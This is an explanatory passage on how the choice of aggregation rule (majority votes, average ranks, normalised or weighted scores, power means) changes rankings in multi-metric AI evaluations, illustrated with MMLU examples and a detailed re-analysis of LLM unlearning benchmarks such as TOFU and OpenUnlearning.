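A k-of-n rule with k above half of n is a majority rule. If n is odd and there are no ties, it always picks a winner between two models. With three or more models, its verdicts can contradict each other. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from the formal logic questions of MMLU, the general knowledge test, which covers 57 subjects. Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and shorter answers:

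| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model wins one comparison by two metrics to one and loses the other by the same margin, so no model is best under a 2-of-3 rule. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785.

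Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every trio of models and every set of three metrics from a list of six, so nearly every subject contains a cycle somewhere, but a typical comparison may not. In a separate analysis of many combinations of models and metrics, only 1.7% of the cases with three models and three metrics lacked a consistent majority ranking. Random orderings would produce a cycle in 5.6% of such cases, because the second and third metrics must give the two rotations of the first metric's order, which happens in 2 of the 36 combinations of orders they can give. Larger comparisons are more likely to lack a consistent ranking, as 20% of the cases with nine models and three metrics did.

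Cycles matter for safety methods when a team updates a model in steps. For example, a model might score 80 on each of three metrics, and each update might raise two metrics by 1 point and lower the third by 3. If each update lowers a different metric, the scores go from 80, 80, 80 to 81, 81, 77, then to 82, 78, 78, and then to 79, 79, 79. Every update passes a 2-of-3 rule against the previous version, yet the final model is worse than the first on every metric.

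Any k-of-n rule with k below n allows a series of passing updates to leave every metric lower than it started. Each metric must fall at least once, and a passing update can lower at most n − k metrics, so the decline takes at least n/(n − k) updates. The minimum is three updates under a 3-of-5 rule and five under a 4-of-5 rule. A team that also compares each version with the original will notice the decline.

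### Average ranks depend on which other models are in the table

One way to avoid cycles is to rank the models on each metric and average each model's ranks, since averages can always be put in order. This method is called the Borda count. When there are no ties, it gives the same order as the mean win rate, which is common on AI leaderboards. A model's mean win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over tasks.

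The cost is that a model's average rank depends on its competitors. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, construct an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, to which they add a fourth, D:

| Number of tasks | Order before D, best first | Order after D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
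| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7, so A and B tie for first place. With D included, A has 16 wins, B has 19 and C has 9 (the paper misprints A's win rate as 17/36 instead of 16/36). B now leads because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six. The order of A, B and C has not changed on any task, and A still beats B on six of the nine.

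The same thing happens with real models. For each MMLU subject, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models, ordered them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth before Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank on time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude dropped to fifth overall, one place behind GPT-3.5.

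Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured how often such flips occur under different voting rules. They started with two random systems from GLUE, a set of language tasks, added the other systems one at a time, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. The order changed 8.0 times on average under the Borda count and 2.8 times under Copeland's rule, which ranks each system by its majority wins minus its majority losses. It never changed under average scores, because a system's average depends only on its own results.

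A claim in a safety paper like "our method has the best average rank" may therefore depend on which weaker methods the researchers included in the comparison.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that these defects have no general cure. Suppose a rule has to rank three or more models using only the order of the models on each of two or more metrics. No such rule can meet all these requirements:

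- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of orders.
- If one model beats another on every metric, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each metric, and not on any third model.
- No single metric always determines the result.

Majority violates the first requirement when its comparisons form a cycle, and dominance violates it by leaving many pairs unranked. Average ranks violate the third requirement. A team that judges methods only by refusals of harmful requests violates the last. The theorem needs at least three candidates, so it does not restrict a comparison between one method and one baseline. It becomes relevant when a paper ranks a new method among several older ones.

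The theorem requires the rule to work for every combination of orders, and real metrics may never produce the troublesome ones. Gordienko and colleagues studied three conditions under which majority gives a consistent ranking and meets the other requirements too:

- The models are single-peaked if they can stand in one line so that, on every metric, results get steadily worse in both directions from the best model.
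- They are group-separable if every set of three or more models contains a smaller group that each metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- They are distance-restricted if any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable models also require an odd number of metrics. Results on questions about human ageing are a single-peaked example. A newer GPT-4 version was the most accurate, an older GPT-4 version gave the shortest answers, and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. If the models are arranged on a line with the older GPT-4 in the middle, each metric has a single peak. The older GPT-4 beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

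The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. At least one condition held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of these combinations. Single-peakedness held throughout for 40.9%, group separability for 34.7% and the distance restriction for 13.2%. The type of metric made a large difference, as the results for sets of three metrics show. The percentages count individual subjects:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority consistent |
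|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

A consistent result in the second row is no evidence that the majority rule balanced the goals fairly. The accuracy metrics check the same answers in slightly different ways, so two of them will usually agree and form a majority regardless of the efficiency metric. The majority ranking then mostly reproduces the accuracy ranking.

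When the conditions fail, majority may still be usable. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for comparing simpler machine-learning methods, only 4 datasets met a condition, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one method beat every other, though there was a cycle among the rest. For the remaining cases, the paper recommends reporting the smallest group of models in which each one beats every model outside the group.

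All these metrics measure capability or efficiency, so we can't apply the frequencies to safety, but the conditions do suggest when majority comparisons might cycle. If several safety methods differ only in how cautious they make a model, we can order them from least to most cautious. Refusals of harmful requests then peak at the most cautious end and answers to harmless requests at the least cautious end, so majority comparisons should be consistent. Cycles become possible when the methods also differ in another way, such as when one damages general ability.

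### Normalisation is a hidden weight

A weighted score uses the size of the differences between models as well as their order on each metric, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. Seconds and percentages cannot sensibly be averaged, so evaluators first normalise the metrics, or convert them to a common scale. A popular method sets the lowest score among the compared models to 0 and the highest to 1. A change of d points then becomes d divided by the range of scores, which has the same effect as giving the metric a weight proportional to 1/range.

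The invented method from the first section gained 10, 12 and 1 points on three metrics, lost 1 on general ability and lost 7 on answers to harmless requests. With equal weights it passed, 79 to 76. Suppose the compared models span 50 points on each of the other four metrics but only 10 points on harmless requests, from 88% to 98%. Normalisation divides each change by its metric's span, so the changes sum to (10 + 12 + 1 − 1)/50 − 7/10 = 0.44 − 0.70 = −0.26, and the method fails. The team still reports "equal weights", but in the original points harmless requests account for 56% of the weight, or (1/10)/(1/10 + 4/50).

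If the team adds a poor model that answers only 48% of harmless requests, the range on that metric also grows to 50 points. A one-point change in the original scores then counts equally on all five metrics again, and the method passes. Normalising by the range of the compared models brings back the dependence on unrelated models that a plain average avoids.

Even when every metric is a percentage, the average change can depend on whether a team uses success rates or failure rates. Suppose a method takes success rates from 80 to 90, 60 to 72, 70 to 71, 95 to 88 and 75 to 74. The relative changes average to an improvement of 5.0%. The corresponding failure rates go from 20 to 10, 40 to 28, 30 to 29, 5 to 12 and 25 to 26. These are relative changes of −50%, −30%, −3%, +140% and +4%, so failures rise by 12% on average. The same results make the method look better by the first calculation and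 worse by the second. The difference comes almost entirely from harmless requests, where a small loss of success more than doubles the failures.

Zhang and Hardt tested how much this kind of rescaling can affect rankings on existing benchmarks. If an evaluator replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones, every model's expected score moves towards chance level. The models keep their order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task counts for less in the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mix of such changes that would change the overall ranking most.

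They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which measures how differently a benchmark's tasks rank the models on a scale from 0 to 1. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mix reversed 54% of model pairs. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE had diversities of 0.16 and 0.13, and their worst mixes reversed 11% and 12% of pairs. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. Benchmarks that use win rates showed a similar but weaker pattern when they added unrelated models.

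These are worst cases, because the search could shrink a task's influence to about a hundredth of its original size, which no evaluator would do by accident. Not every such reversal is a defect, since a ranking should change with the weights if the tasks measure different things. The finding is still a problem for safety evaluation, because evaluators want metrics that cover different kinds of harm and usefulness, and the verdict depends most on how metrics are combined when they are this varied.

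### The weights under which a verdict holds

A team can show how much its verdict depends on the weights by reporting the range over which it holds. If a method loses l points on one metric and gains g points on average on the others, which share the rest of the weight equally, it passes while the first metric's weight is below

g/(g + l)

For the invented method this is 5.5/(5.5 + 7), the 44% found earlier for harmless requests.

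The same calculation applies to the two leading models in the Institute's table. Claude's average lead in the last three categories is (0.05 + 0.02 + 0)/3 = 0.023, and GPT-5's lead on system risks is 0.17. If the last three categories have equal weights, Claude has the higher weighted score only if system risks carry less than 0.023/(0.023 + 0.17), or 12%, of the total weight (calculated from the published scores), compared with 25% when all four categories are weighted equally. Ranking Claude above GPT-5 therefore requires treating system risks as much less important than the other categories.

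We can also compare weightings without assuming that the other metrics have equal weights. If dᵢ is the change on metric i and wᵢ its weight, the method passes whenever the sum of wᵢdᵢ is positive. A weighting is any set of five non-negative weights that add up to 1. When all the changes differ, the share of possible weightings under which the method passes is the sum, over the metrics that improved, of dᵢ⁴ divided by the product of (dᵢ − dⱼ) over the other four metrics j. For the changes 10, 12, 1, −7 and −1, the terms are −2.971, 3.816 and 0.001, which add up to 84.6%. The method therefore passes under most weightings but fails under a sizeable minority. This share is not the probability that the method is good, because nobody chooses weights at random.

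A method dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, in which case no choice of weights can make it lose. If it is worse on even one metric, a critic can make it lose by putting enough weight on that metric.

Choosing weights after seeing the results can favour a method just as much. Rofin and colleagues used linear programming to look for weights under which a given system would beat every other in a weighted majority vote. On SuperGLUE they found such weights for 10 of 22 systems. Google's T5, for example, could win if two of the tasks had half the weight each and the rest had none. No weights would make any of the other 12 systems win. So when a paper announces its weights together with its results, a win shows only that some weights favour its method. The weights need a justification that does not depend on the method winning.

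### How far gains may offset losses

Weights are only part of the choice. A team must also decide whether a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arranges the usual averages in one family, with an exponent p that controls this:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score, which amounts to judging a model by its worst metric. Lowering p makes it harder for strong results to offset a weak one. For example, a model with scores of 99 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 9.9, a harmonic mean of 2.0 and a lowest score of 1.

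Fourati applied this family of means to published scores for GPT-5 on ten mental abilities. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero should also make the geometric mean zero, but the calculation replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would multiply the geometric mean of the ten scores by 1000^(1/10), or about 2, so the 16% depends on an arbitrary constant as well as the model's abilities. Fourati's preferred measure averages over exponents from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24%, but it still requires choosing a range.

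The harmonic mean and the worst-metric rule penalize low scores, but a loss on a high score has little effect on the result, so they may be less cautious options for safety than they seem. The table applies each rule to the invented method, whose model answers 88% of harmless requests, compared with 95% for the baseline. The last column gives the share of harmless requests the model would have to answer to pass if its other results stayed the same.

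| Rule | Baseline | Method | Harmless requests needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 76.0 | 79.0 | More than 73.0% |
| Geometric mean | 75.1 | 78.6 | More than 70.3% |
| Harmonic mean | 74.3 | 78.2 | More than 68.0% |
| Worst metric | 60.0 | 71.0 | More than 60.0% |

The supposedly strict rules would accept the largest loss on harmless requests, because the method improves the baseline's weakest metric, resistance to attacks, while lowering its strongest. In a power mean, the value of one extra point is proportional to sᵖ⁻¹. Under the harmonic mean, a point gained at 60 is therefore worth (95/60)², or 2.5 times as much as a point lost at 95. Under the worst-metric rule, a point lost at 95 doesn't change the score. A team that wants to prevent losses on harmless requests needs a floor or a non-inferiority margin on that metric rather than a lower exponent.

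The worst-metric rule also ignores improvements on every metric except the worst one, so Fourati considers it too insensitive for measuring progress. It may still suit a system in which one failure can cause serious harm.

### The case for a single score

Even if a team publishes its table without an overall verdict, somebody has to decide whether to use the method, and that decision implicitly gives a weight to the 7 points on harmless requests. Counting rules also imply weights, because they treat all gains as equal. With an explicit weighted score, a critic can at least dispute a weight, change it and recompute the result, but only if the team publishes the separate scores, the weights and the normalisation as well as the total.

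Rofin and colleagues point out that there is no correct ranking against which to check the choice of rule. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked fifteenth by average score but second under two of the voting rules they applied. On SuperGLUE, it ranked first under three rules, but not by average score. Those rules rewarded being best on individual tasks, and humans were best on several. Whether AI systems had overtaken people on these benchmarks therefore depended partly on the voting rule.

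How metrics are grouped can also change which model ranks first. In another test, Rofin and colleagues compared seven small language models on performance, computational efficiency and social bias, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A weighted Borda count over all the individual measures put DistilBERT first. When they first ranked the models within each of the three groups and then combined the three rankings with the same weights, ALBERT came first. A safety team with six metrics for attacks and one for harmless requests must also choose whether to combine all seven directly or rank within each group first.

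Large gains on only a few metrics can also raise the arithmetic mean substantially. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to top a leaderboard, assuming that training on a task raises its score to 100%. On MMLU, the typical model needed training on 16 of the 57 subjects under the arithmetic mean, 23 under the median, 29 under pairwise majority and 44.5 under the mean win rate. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks, it needed training on 13 under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. Real training on test questions would probably help less and might damage other abilities, but the assumption is the same for every rule.

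Resistance to gaming therefore conflicts with stability. HELM, Stanford University's framework for evaluating language models, originally used the mean win rate because its tests had different scales. In 2025 its capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depended on which models were included and were sensitive to small differences in scores. The switch removed the rank flips, but mean scores were also the rule that took the least training to game on MMLU.

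## One comparison of unlearning methods, scored in different ways

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information, such as private facts, copyrighted text or dangerous technical knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods and ranked them with two scores, only one of which included privacy. SimNPO came first and GradDiff last when privacy was included, but GradDiff came first and SimNPO sixth when it was left out. Both rankings used the same trained models and the same results on each metric.

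### The task and the gold standard

The comparison uses TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark about 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from training on the benchmark. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then use an unlearning method to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of them (the forget set). The other authors form the retain set. Dorna and colleagues used a small model, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2.

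Researchers can also train a fresh copy of the model on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the gold standard because it has never seen the forget set, so perfect unlearning should produce a model that behaves just like it. People want unlearning methods because retraining a large commercial model after every deletion request would cost far too much, but retraining a small model on a few thousand questions takes little compute.

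The gold standard, a model never trained on text about the forgotten authors, can still get some questions about them right, for example by guessing that an author writes in English. It also answers in normal sentences. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a method suppresses the original answers more than that. After gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the original answers less likely, the model answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". This answer scored 0.00 on three common measures of remembered knowledge, which looks like perfect forgetting.

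The eight methods in the comparison are designed to avoid this in different ways. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO and SimNPO also push the model away from the original answers, but more gently. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to say "I don't know", and AltPO trains it to give plausible false answers. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions, adjusted to make the original words less likely.

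### What the three scores measure

Dorna and colleagues combined ten metrics into scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. Each score is a harmonic mean, so a very low value on one metric makes the whole score low.

The forgetting score (which the paper labels "memorization", although higher means less memory) subtracts each of four metrics from 1 before combining them:

- Extraction strength is high if the model can complete an answer after seeing only a little of its beginning.
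- Exact memorization is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct answer that the model predicts.
- Paraphrased probability is the probability that the model gives to a reworded correct answer.
- The truth ratio is the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of the correct answer and a similar false one.

A model with no information about an author should assign similar probabilities to the true answer and a similar false one, so its truth ratio should be near 0.5. Only a model that consistently gives the false answer a higher probability would get close to 0. Unlearning should therefore not aim for a perfect forgetting score of 1. The retrained model scores 0.31.

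The privacy score is based on four membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to infer whether a text was in its training data. It measures how closely each attack's success on the unlearned model matches its success on the retrained model, so the retrained model scores 1.00 by definition. A model loses points if it still remembers the forget set, which makes it unusually confident about those texts, or if it has forgotten too aggressively, since unusually low confidence can also reveal that the texts were in the training data.

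The utility score combines two metrics. The first, TOFU's Model Utility, is itself a harmonic mean of nine numbers, from three measures each applied to the retain set, real authors and facts about the world. The second is fluency, which a classifier measures by checking whether the model's answers about the forgotten authors are gibberish. Dorna and colleagues rescaled the results so that the model before unlearning scores 1.

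### Two scores and two winners

The table gives the published results. The three-part score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, and the two-part score leaves out privacy.

| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Three-part | Two-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained (gold standard) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47* |
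| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

*Recalculated from the published components. The paper prints 0.58.

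GradDiff's privacy score is 0.00327 before rounding. Its three-part score is 3/(1/0.97 + 1/0.00327 + 1/0.79), or about 0.01, because the privacy term is 306 and the other two add up to 2.3. Without privacy, the score is 2/(1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 0.87.

Between these two scores lies a range of weights. If privacy has weight w and forgetting and utility share the rest equally, the weighted harmonic mean is

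1/(w/privacy + (1 − w)/2 × (1/forgetting + 1/utility))

Setting this equal for pairs of methods gives the weights at which the winner changes (calculated from the published scores):

| Weight on privacy | Winner |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.06% | GradDiff |
| 0.06% to about 4% | AltPO |
| About 4% to 30% | RMU |
| More than about 30% | SimNPO |

GradDiff ranks first only if privacy gets almost no weight. SimNPO ranks first under equal weights, which give privacy 33%, but RMU would take the lead if privacy's weight were slightly lower.

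### The same table under other rules

The next table applies three more rules to the same published scores. GradDiff's arithmetic mean, for example, is (0.97 + 0.003 + 0.79)/3 = 0.59. The last column shows how many other methods each method beats on at least two of the three scores.

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Worst metric | 2-of-3 wins, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.32 | 7 |
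| GradDiff | 0.59 | 0.003 | 2 |
| AltPO | 0.55 | 0.06 | 4 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 4 |
| IdkDPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 4 |
| UNDIAL | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1 |
| IdkNLL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 1 |

GradDiff ranks last on the three-part harmonic mean but second on the arithmetic mean, where its forgetting score of 0.97 makes up for a privacy score near zero. On a weighted arithmetic mean, SimNPO stays ahead of GradDiff only if privacy has more than 26% of the weight, because GradDiff leads by 0.22 on the average of forgetting and utility but trails by 0.627 on privacy (0.22/(0.22 + 0.627) = 0.26).

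RMU wins under the worst-metric rule because none of its scores is terrible, though all are mediocre. But it loses five of its seven 2-of-3 contests. For example, it loses to NPO because it has slightly worse forgetting (0.47 to 0.52) and worse utility, despite far better privacy (0.50 to 0.06). SimNPO beats every other method in these contests, although it beats NPO on utility by only 0.01.

Dominance eliminates only three methods. SimNPO beats UNDIAL and IdkNLL on all three scores, and AltPO matches IdkDPO on privacy and utility to two decimal places but forgets more. No method dominates any of the other five (SimNPO, RMU, AltPO, NPO and GradDiff), which include both the first- and last-ranked methods on the three-part score.

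A minimum utility score changes the result again. In a separate test of the metrics, Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, reasoning that nobody would use them. Requiring a utility score of at least 0.80 in this table excludes RMU, UNDIAL and GradDiff, though GradDiff misses by only 0.01. AltPO then comes first in the two-part ranking, and SimNPO still comes first in the three-part one.

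### Checking the rules against the gold standard

Unlike most safety comparisons, this one allows a partial check of the pass rules. No unlearning method should beat a model retrained without the data, so a rule that ranks a method above that model is rewarding something other than successful unlearning.

The two-part score fails this check. The retrained model, which is the ideal, scores 2 × 0.31 × 0.99/(0.31 + 0.99) = 0.47. Six of the eight methods score higher, and GradDiff scores nearly twice as high. The paper's two-part table lists 0.58 for the retrained model, but that is the model's three-part score, which seems to have been carried over by mistake. Even against 0.58, four methods would score higher.

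Some of the rules that include privacy also fail to rank the retrained model first. Its lowest score on any metric is 0.31, below the lowest scores of RMU (0.47) and SimNPO (0.32). It also loses to SimNPO on two of the three metrics, forgetting and utility, by 0.01 each, although it leads by 0.37 on privacy. Dominance never ranks a method above the retrained model, but it ranks only UNDIAL and IdkNLL below it. The three-part harmonic mean and the arithmetic mean both rank the retrained model first, at 0.58 and (0.31 + 1.00 + 0.99)/3 = 0.77.

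Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the retrained model gets full marks for privacy by definition, so any average that gives privacy enough weight will rank it first. The weighted harmonic mean does so once privacy has about 19% of the weight. Requiring a pass rules out the weights under which GradDiff or AltPO wins, but it does not settle whether RMU or SimNPO is better, since RMU wins when privacy's weight is up to about 30% and SimNPO wins above that.

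The underlying problem is that the forgetting score has no upper target. The retrained model scores 0.31, yet the score keeps rewarding methods all the way up to 1. Privacy corrects for this indirectly, since it is the only one of the three scores that compares a method with the retrained model. A more direct correction is to score forgetting by its distance from 0.31:

1 − |forgetting − 0.31|/0.31, or 0 if this is negative

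The model before unlearning then scores 0 and the retrained model scores 1. SimNPO scores 1 − 0.01/0.31 = 0.97, and GradDiff, which overshoots by 0.66, scores 0. When this score is combined with utility in a harmonic mean, the retrained model gets 0.99, above all five unlearning methods. SimNPO gets 0.98, UNDIAL 0.82, RMU 0.54, and AltPO and GradDiff 0 (calculated from the published scores). So a score without privacy can pass the check and still rank SimNPO first among the unlearning methods, as long as it counts excessive forgetting as an error.

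### Why include privacy, and why leave it out

Dorna and colleagues took the three-part score from the ranking procedure of a 2025 unlearning competition in the SemEval series of language-processing contests. They argue that the privacy score matters because it detects over-forgetting, and that SimNPO's low forgetting score is a strength because it is close to the retrained model's. This reasoning fits a request to delete someone's personal data, where the aim is a model that looks as if it had never been trained on the data.

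The main argument against the privacy score is that developers who use unlearning in practice can't calculate it. The calculation requires a retrained model and a set of unseen texts closely matching the forget set. These developers have neither, and if they had the retrained model, they could use it instead of unlearning. Scoring forgetting by its distance from the retrained model also requires that model.

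The privacy metrics, which carry a third of the weight in the final ranking, are also less reliable than the forgetting metrics. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 60 models, half of which had learned the facts in the forget set, and measured how well each metric separated the two halves. They then checked whether each metric stayed reliable when they compressed unlearned models or trained them again on the forgotten facts. Extraction strength had the highest overall score, 0.85. The four membership inference attacks, which measure privacy, separated the two halves well but did not stay reliable in the later tests, and three of them had the lowest overall scores, between 0.61 and 0.67.

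The definition of privacy also affects how a method scores. *Less is More* (2026) measures how far an attack's success is from chance, rather than from its success on a retrained model. On that measure, gradient ascent had nearly the lowest privacy risk of the methods tested. But an attack can also drop to chance level because the model has become useless on all texts, so a good result on this measure has to be read alongside a utility score.

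Over-forgetting may be acceptable for some purposes. A developer who wants to remove knowledge about biological weapons may not care whether an attacker can tell that something was removed. WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, still has a natural target score, since a model without this knowledge should get about 25% on four-option questions.

### Choosing which version of each method to test

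Privacy also complicates the choice of which models to rank. Each method has settings, such as the learning rate, that control how strongly it changes the model. Dorna and colleagues allowed up to 27 trials per method and used the two-part score to pick one model from each set of trials, because they thought tuning should use only information a real developer would have. (The settings they list make 27 combinations for each of five methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL.) They then ranked the chosen models with the three-part score.

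Suppose, as an invented example, that an aggressive trial of a method scores 0.90 for forgetting, 0.01 for privacy and 0.80 for utility, while a gentler trial scores 0.35, 0.60 and 0.95. Their two-part scores, which leave out privacy, are 0.85 and 0.51, so the researchers pick the aggressive version. Its three-part score is 0.03, whereas the gentler version would have scored 0.54. The final table would make the method look very bad at protecting privacy, even though the gentler version did so reasonably well.

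This may have happened to GradDiff. Its result shows how it performs when researchers select for strong forgetting, not necessarily the best it can do on all three scores. SimNPO went through the same selection, so none of its trials can have scored above 0.49 on the two-part score. SimNPO won the final ranking partly because none of its trials produced a version that forgot aggressively while staying useful. The selection would have preferred such a version, which would probably have scored worse on privacy.

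Dorna and colleagues say that the choice of model during tuning can change the rankings significantly, and they leave open which metrics to use for that choice. They released all the trained models, so others can repeat the selection with a different score.

### Which score later papers chose

Later papers that propose new methods have used both scores. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) kept privacy in the overall TOFU score but selected models on forgetting and utility alone, as Dorna and colleagues did. They describe their method as competitive on TOFU.

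Li and colleagues proposed two methods, BS-T and BS-S, which suppress the answers a model is most confident in as well as the original ones. They describe their evaluation as following OpenUnlearning, but their overall score leaves out privacy. It is the two-part score that Dorna and colleagues used for tuning and to show how the ranking changes without privacy. On this score, BS-S beat all its rivals in all nine combinations of three model sizes and three forget set sizes.

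In Li and colleagues' results, the retrained model also ranks first in all nine settings, so the two-part score passes the check it failed before. With the same one-billion-parameter model and a 10% forget set, GradDiff's forgetting score was 0.49, below the retrained model's 0.58, whereas in the earlier comparison it was far above. The two papers scale their scores differently, so only comparisons within each table are valid. But the two-part score is evidently less misleading when none of the tested models forgets much more than the retrained one.

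Li and colleagues' main table has no privacy scores, but a later paper allows a partial check. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, EASE, with BS-S and others. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its forgetting and utility scores for BS-S, BS-T, NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff are identical to Li and colleagues'. It also reports forget quality, one of TOFU's two original metrics, which measures how closely the unlearned model's truth ratios match the retrained model's. With forget quality added to the harmonic mean as a third part, BS-S still scores higher than the other four methods on all three forget sets. On the 10% set, it scores 0.62, and the runner-up, NPO, scores 0.60. That part of the claim therefore holds, though this check does not cover the other two rivals, RMU and WGA.

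In the same figures, GradDiff beats SimNPO on this larger model for every forget set, whether or not the score includes forget quality. SimNPO's first place in the original comparison therefore depended on the model and the selected versions as well as on the pass rule.

Cong and colleagues also used the two-part score for their main claim, that EASE had the best overall score in five of six settings. The table shows the best method in each setting, first by the published two-part score and then by a three-part score, calculated from the published scores, that adds forget quality.

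| Model | Forget set | Best, two-part | Best with forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 1% | EASE, 0.67 | EASE, 0.75 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 5% | EASE, 0.64 | EASE, 0.71 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 10% | EASE, 0.63 | EASE, 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1% | EASE, 0.61 | EASE, 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5% | EASE, 0.64 | SOUL, 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 10% | BS-S, 0.64 | SOUL, 0.63 |

For example, on the 5% set with Llama 3.1, EASE scores 3/(1/0.60 + 1/0.71 + 1/0.68) = 0.66, and SOUL, an older method, scores 3/(1/0.60 + 1/0.84 + 1/0.63) = 0.68. EASE now wins four settings instead of five, so the claim mostly holds. However, EASE's published score is higher than the retrained model's in two of the six settings (0.67 to 0.64 and 0.64 to 0.62), which suggests that the two-part score again reflects more than successful unlearning.

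Forget quality is an imperfect substitute for the privacy score because it is a p-value. It comes from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and a high value means the test found no clear difference from the retrained model. As with "no significant loss", a weak test makes success easier. A 1% forget set has 40 questions, so the gap has to reach about 1.36 × √(2/40) = 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level. With the 400 questions of a 10% set, a gap of 0.10 is enough. EASE's forget quality on Llama 2 falls from 0.99 to 0.92 to 0.65 as the forget set grows, and some of that fall may reflect a more sensitive test. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes one method as achieving "statistically significant forgetting" when the test had found no significant difference from the retrained model.

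### Papers that report the metrics separately

TOFU originally reported forget quality and Model Utility separately. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does so, and adds a measure of how much the model's answers overlap with the original ones. Separate scores let readers apply their own pass rule, but authors usually still make a claim that depends on one. *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) claims that its method is the only one with the best result on both of its privacy metrics and essentially unchanged utility. This amounts to requiring the best score on two metrics and a minimum score on the third. The method kept 99.85% of the model's utility, but it reduced the two privacy risks by only 5.3% and 3.0% compared with the model before unlearning.

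*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds a procedure to existing unlearning methods and reports that the procedure improves all four metrics on average across those methods. This claim requires every metric to improve, but only on average, so an individual method could still get worse on one of them.

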